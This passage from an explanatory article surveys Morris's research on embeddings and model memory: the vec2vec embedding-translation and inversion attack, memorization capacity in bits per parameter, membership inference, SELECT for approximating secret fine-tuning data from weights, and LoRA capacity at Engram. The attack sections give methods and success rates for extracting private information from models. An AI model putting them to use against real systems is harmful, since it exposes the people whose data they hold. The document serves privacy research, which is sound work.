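Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answered this objection in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with vec2vec, a method that translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker can use. The method builds on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that models converge on similar representations as they grow because they all learn about the same world. The numbers in two models' embeddings may look unrelated, but the pattern of which texts are close together should be similar.

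If the attacker had the same texts embedded by both models, learning to translate would be easy. Vec2vec works without any such pairs. It trains a network to meet three main requirements:

- A second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell the translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should end up where it started.
- Texts should keep their distances from one another.

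When vec2vec translated embeddings from a model called GTE to one called GTR, the result was closest to the correct embedding out of 8,192 in 91% of cases. Without the second or the third requirement, that fell to about zero. The attacker also needs many stolen embeddings. Accuracy was 81% with 50,000 of them, but only 1% with 10,000. The two training sets contained different texts from the same collection, which probably made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker, who can't be sure what kind of text the database holds. On medical records, the same translation was right only 12% of the time.

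Vec2vec can't yet recover the exact text. Jha and colleagues ran an existing inversion method on translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. For the best pairs of models, the output revealed some information about 80% of the emails, as judged by GPT-4o, though it could be fairly little. From an email about trades, addressed to John, the method produced a phrase about future transactions and "John G". The translations are probably too imprecise to reveal more. Translations from GTE to GTR had an average similarity of about 0.75 to the correct embedding, and in the Nabo Gass example, a guess with a similarity of 0.85 still had the wrong birthday and birthplace. A private embedding model therefore still protects the wording of a text, but it may not hide the topic or the names.

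### Building better embeddings

Morris also worked on making embeddings more useful. Nomic Embed (2024), whose parameters, code and training data are all public, accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens and outperformed text-embedding-ada-002 on standard tests. Embedding models normally process each document alone, so they can't take into account that the word "football" does nothing to distinguish one report from another in a collection of football reports. In "Contextual Document Embeddings" (2024), Morris and Rush built a model that first embeds a sample of documents from the collection, then uses those embeddings as context when it embeds each document. They also trained it on batches of similar documents, so that it had to learn finer distinctions. Both changes improved search, especially on subjects unlike the training data.

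## Measuring what models store in their weights

Inversion recovers text from a model's activations. In 2025 Morris also published two papers about what models store in their weights. He told Latent Space that a file of weights looks like random numbers but is a highly compressed mixture of the training data and the training algorithm. He didn't think researchers had the right words to discuss its contents.

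### Usable information

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information only partly helps measure what a model stores. Morris gives the example of two text files, one containing a paragraph about New York City in plain English and the other containing the same paragraph encrypted. By Shannon's measure, both hold the same number of bits, because decryption loses nothing, but a reader can learn about New York only from the first.

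Morris describes the difference using an idea from a 2020 paper by Yilun Xu and colleagues, *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. They measure usable information by how much better an observer can predict something after seeing a signal, using only a limited set of prediction methods. The encrypted file has less usable information for an observer who can't break the encryption, because that observer learns nothing from it.

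On this measure, computation can add information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. Morris thought this might help explain why a pretrained model learns a new task better than one with random weights, even if neither has seen data from the task. Pretraining may have done some of the processing in advance. Finzi and five co-authors (2026) develop the same idea, starting from apparent paradoxes such as the rule that a fixed transformation of data can never add information.

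Morris said "I don't think we know what a bit is yet" in deep learning, and he expected to graduate without having worked it out. He mostly used ordinary bits for his measurement of model capacity.

### What counts as memorization

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argued that getting a model to output a text proves little about whether the model memorized it, although researchers had often used that test. A model will output "cat" a thousand times if asked to, and a model that can do arithmetic may give the right value of 2^100 without ever having seen it.

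The group, which included researchers at Meta, Google DeepMind, Cornell and NVIDIA, defined memorization by compression instead. If a model helps you write a text in fewer bits, the model contains information about that text. Some of that information is general, such as English grammar, so they subtract whatever a reference model already provides. The reference model stands for the general patterns in the data. What remains is "unintended memorization":

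mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here x is the text, θ is the reference model and θ̂ is the trained model under study. H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, given the models after the bar. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so the group estimated it from probabilities. If a model assigns a text probability p, the text takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. For the second term, they used whichever of the two models gave the text the higher probability.

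Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2^−200 and the trained model gives it 2^−150. The sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, so the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the reference model predicts the sentence better, the measured memorization is zero.

The result depends on the choice of reference model, and none is perfect for real text. Random strings avoid this problem. The group drew each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a 64-token string carries 704. Because the strings have no patterns to learn, no model can predict a new one better than chance, and any bits a trained model saves on its training strings must come from storing them.

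### The plateau at 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of random strings of different sizes, for a million steps each. The models memorized the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off, and the group took the highest total as each model's capacity. One model stored between 3.56 and 3.65 million bits whether it trained on 16,000 strings, which hold about 11 million bits, or on far more. It stored fewer bits from the two largest datasets, probably because it hadn't trained on them for long enough.

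Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, models trained at 16-bit precision stored between 2.86 and 3.94 bits per parameter, with an average of 3.51. At 32-bit precision the average was 3.83, so doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised capacity by only 9%. The group also used its capacity estimate to predict total memorization for strings of different lengths and vocabularies of different sizes, and these predictions were off by less than 2% on average.

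At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could memorize 3.6 billion bits, or about 450 megabytes. Its weights would take up 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. This assumes that the rate holds for models 50 times larger than any in the random-string experiment. If it also holds at 8 billion parameters, a model of that size could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes by the group's estimate, which is nearly 2,000 times that capacity. Text can't be compressed that much, so such a model can't have memorized more than a small part of its training data.

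### When real text exceeds capacity

The group repeated the experiment with web text after removing duplicates. Memorization again rose with dataset size until it neared the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to learn general patterns.

Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Researchers already knew this pattern as double descent. Morris and colleagues could say where it begins because they had measured both the dataset and the model in bits. They suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this sharing produces generalization. The timing of the improvement is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

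With enough training data, the model completed texts it had trained on no more often than texts it had never seen. So when the data is deduplicated, extracting a passage may show only that the passage was predictable.

The group used the same measurements to predict the success of membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest attack guesses that it was if the model predicts the text unusually well. The group's formula implies that this attack does no better than chance on an average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as they say all contemporary models have. They tested the formula on GPT-2 models of about 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Its predictions were close when the attack was nearly useless or nearly perfect, but where it predicted a score of 0.75, the attack on the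 smaller model scored 0.66. The paper's statement that predictions were "generally within 1.5 points" therefore overstates the formula's accuracy, though the overall trend held.

These results describe averages, so they offer only limited reassurance about privacy. In a model trained on English text past its capacity, the most memorized passages were those with the rarest words, and 17 of the top 20 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one whole Japanese passage when given only its first token. A person's name or an account number is also a rare string, so the texts that most need protection may be among those a model is most likely to memorize.

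### How firm is the number?

Morris compared the measurement to early attempts to measure gravity, or the size of the Earth from shadows, and expected later researchers to find it "somewhat off in one direction or another". He told Latent Space this was because a newer architecture such as Llama's would probably store more than GPT-2's, and because training doesn't necessarily find the best possible weights, so the experiment gives only a lower bound. With every weight set perfectly, a model might store five bits per parameter. He also had no idea how the models store the data. They might give each string its own small part of the network, or they might learn general operations for storing and loading bits.

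Other researchers have reached different estimates, mostly because they measured different things. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, using made-up facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that this estimate applies to facts the model saw 1,000 times each, and that it drops to 1 bit with 100 exposures. The same paper fits a formula for the smallest model width that can memorize a dataset perfectly, and finds that this width grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

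*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports the lowest figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter. It followed Morris's approach but had models memorize random labels. Capacity still grew nearly linearly with model size, so the result supports Morris's finding that the two are proportional, but not his figure for bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a higher figure, up to about 3.95 bits per parameter, for a model with 2.2 million parameters when all its weights were trained.

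So 3.6 bits per parameter seems about right for small GPT-style models that train for a long time on random tokens, but it isn't a constant for all language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws on a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they store. With that range, a model that held 8 billion bits of facts could have anywhere from 2 to 4 billion parameters.

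The podcast's host suggested that competing to increase how much models can store could be fruitless, because the best memorizer may not be the best generalizer. Morris agreed and said that the storage capacity of GPT models might not matter.

### Guessing the training data from the weights

Measuring a model's capacity doesn't reveal which data it has stored. Morris said his dream was to translate weights back into the text that produced them. He and his colleagues started with the easier problem of recovering the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Many developers release both the base model and the fine-tuned version but keep the fine-tuning dataset secret, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1. Such a dataset often takes up less than a gigabyte, so unlike the original training data, it could easily fit in the weights.

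Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. The difference shows which way the secret data moved the model. Their method, SELECT, then looks for public texts that would move it the same way:

1. It takes a large collection of public text and, for classification tasks, has the fine-tuned model label each item.
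2. It calculates each text's gradient, which indicates how training on that text would change the weights. To save computing, it uses only the last layer and compresses the result to 4,096 numbers.
3. It adds texts one at a time, choosing each so that the combined gradient of the whole set points along the difference between the two models.

Gradients also change as a model trains. The attacker has only the initial and final weights, so SELECT creates artificial intermediate checkpoints by mixing the two in different proportions.

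The texts must be chosen as a set. When the group took the 1,000 texts whose gradients matched best, many were near-copies of each other, and a news classifier trained on them was right 48% of the time, compared with 66% for one trained on random texts. The table compares SELECT with random choice and with the secret data itself. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last two show perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

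| Task | Random texts | SELECT | Secret data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, Llama 3B | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, Llama 1B | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The news result is impressive because SELECT chose from Wikipedia passages and never saw the news articles. The result in the last row is less impressive because a much cruder method, which picked the texts with the lowest perplexity, scored 2.63, almost the same as SELECT.

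SELECT finds public texts that can stand in for the original data, but it does not recover that data, and the texts it finds need not look much like it. On the web-text task, the texts it chose shared no more vocabulary with the secret data than random texts did. If the public collection contains secret data, the method improves as the share of secret data rises, and the group thought an attacker might be able to locate it. But the method can't produce a private document that isn't in the collection. The datasets were small, with 10,000 examples of at most 64 tokens each. Morris said that a company wanting to copy a competitor's data should try the method on trillions of tokens, which nobody seems to have reported doing.

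### Storing an organization's knowledge at Engram

At Engram, Morris works on deliberately putting information into models. According to AI Engineer, he still considers retrieval (searching for documents when a question comes in) useful for information that changes often. A model trained directly on a few documents may memorize them almost perfectly and get worse at answering unfamiliar questions, so Morris recommends training on varied, artificially generated questions about the documents instead.

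Engram combines trained weights with written notes and document search in its work with the legal-software company Harvey, according to AI Engineer's *Engram*. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram reports that training models to use a fixed set of notes raised their accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, and that they then beat leading models given the same notes. These results come from Engram's own tests.

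A firm that trains separate models for many customers wants the trained part to be small. It usually trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the original model, which stays unchanged. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192.

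Choosing the rank is difficult. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learns less efficiently when the data exceeds the adapter's capacity. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (November 24, 2026) proposes a way to predict that point. It measures the dataset in bits by adding up −log₂ of the probability the base model assigns to each token, so text the model already predicts well adds few bits. Engram then measures how much adapters can hold by training them on artificial datasets of known size. In one example, a rank-6 adapter on part of one layer stored 6.67 of 6.75 kilobytes.

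Engram says this predicts the rank a real dataset needs. It also reports that LoRA stores less per parameter as the rank rises, so doubling the rank less than doubles the capacity. The July study of adapter memory found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on its small model, which is the same order of magnitude as the 3.6 for whole models. Engram's post closely follows Morris's approach and cites his work, but the company published it under its own name, and it isn't clear whether he wrote it.

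Some training needs to store very little in a model's weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can shrink an adapter to a single parameter. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, a version of Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This worked only with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Since 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, the base model must already have had most of the ability. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a law firm's files, which the base model has never seen.

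That makes privacy a more serious question for Engram than for most users of LoRA. The company does not seem to have explained publicly how it protects private data once the data is in a model's weights. Training separate models should help keep one customer's data from another. But an adapter is the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which is what SELECT starts from. Someone who stole an adapter couldn't use SELECT to reconstruct private files, but they could load it into the base model and ask it questions. Access within an organization is also a concern, because some employees are allowed to see only some documents, and there is no obvious way to restrict access to part of what a set of weights stores.

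### New datasets or new ideas

In a 2025 Substack essay, *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, Morris counts four major breakthroughs in AI and argues that each made a new source of data usable at scale. Freethink later reprinted the essay.

| Breakthrough | Landmark | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images |
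| Transformers and language models | The transformer, 2017; BERT and GPT, 2018 | Text from the web |
| Learning from human feedback | InstructGPT, 2022 | People's judgments of which answers are better |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that check answers |

Morris argues that the learning methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that without transformers, researchers would probably have found another architecture that could learn from the web. As evidence, he describes a group that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed about as well as BERT on the same data. He takes this as a hint that there is a limit to what a model can learn from any given dataset. If so, the next breakthrough would come from a new source of data, and he suggests robots or video, which people were uploading to YouTube at about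 500 hours a minute.

The host of Latent Space replied that researchers he talked to would somewhat disagree, because a method that learns twice as much from the same data is worth as much as a second dataset, and the best models may owe their quality to hundreds of small improvements. Earlier networks also improve more slowly than transformers as they grow. Morris accepted much of this. He called the value of better optimizers, the procedures that adjust weights during training, "really incredible", because they save so much computing. He said he was partly playing devil's advocate, but still believed that with the right data, methods from around 2015 could almost have produced something like InstructGPT, though he was less sure about reasoning models.

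The essay is most convincing as a warning to researchers who spend all their time on new architectures, but its history is one-sided. The web was full of text long before 2017, and by Morris's own account it took transformers to make use of it. Like his encrypted file, a dataset that no available method can learn from contains information that nobody can use.

### AI policy

Morris does not seem to have taken a public position on AI safety or governance beyond privacy and data protection. He came closest in the SELECT paper, where he and his co-authors advise developers to be cautious about releasing weights because they may reveal training data that a company wants to keep secret. They don't discuss misuse of the released models or call for regulation.
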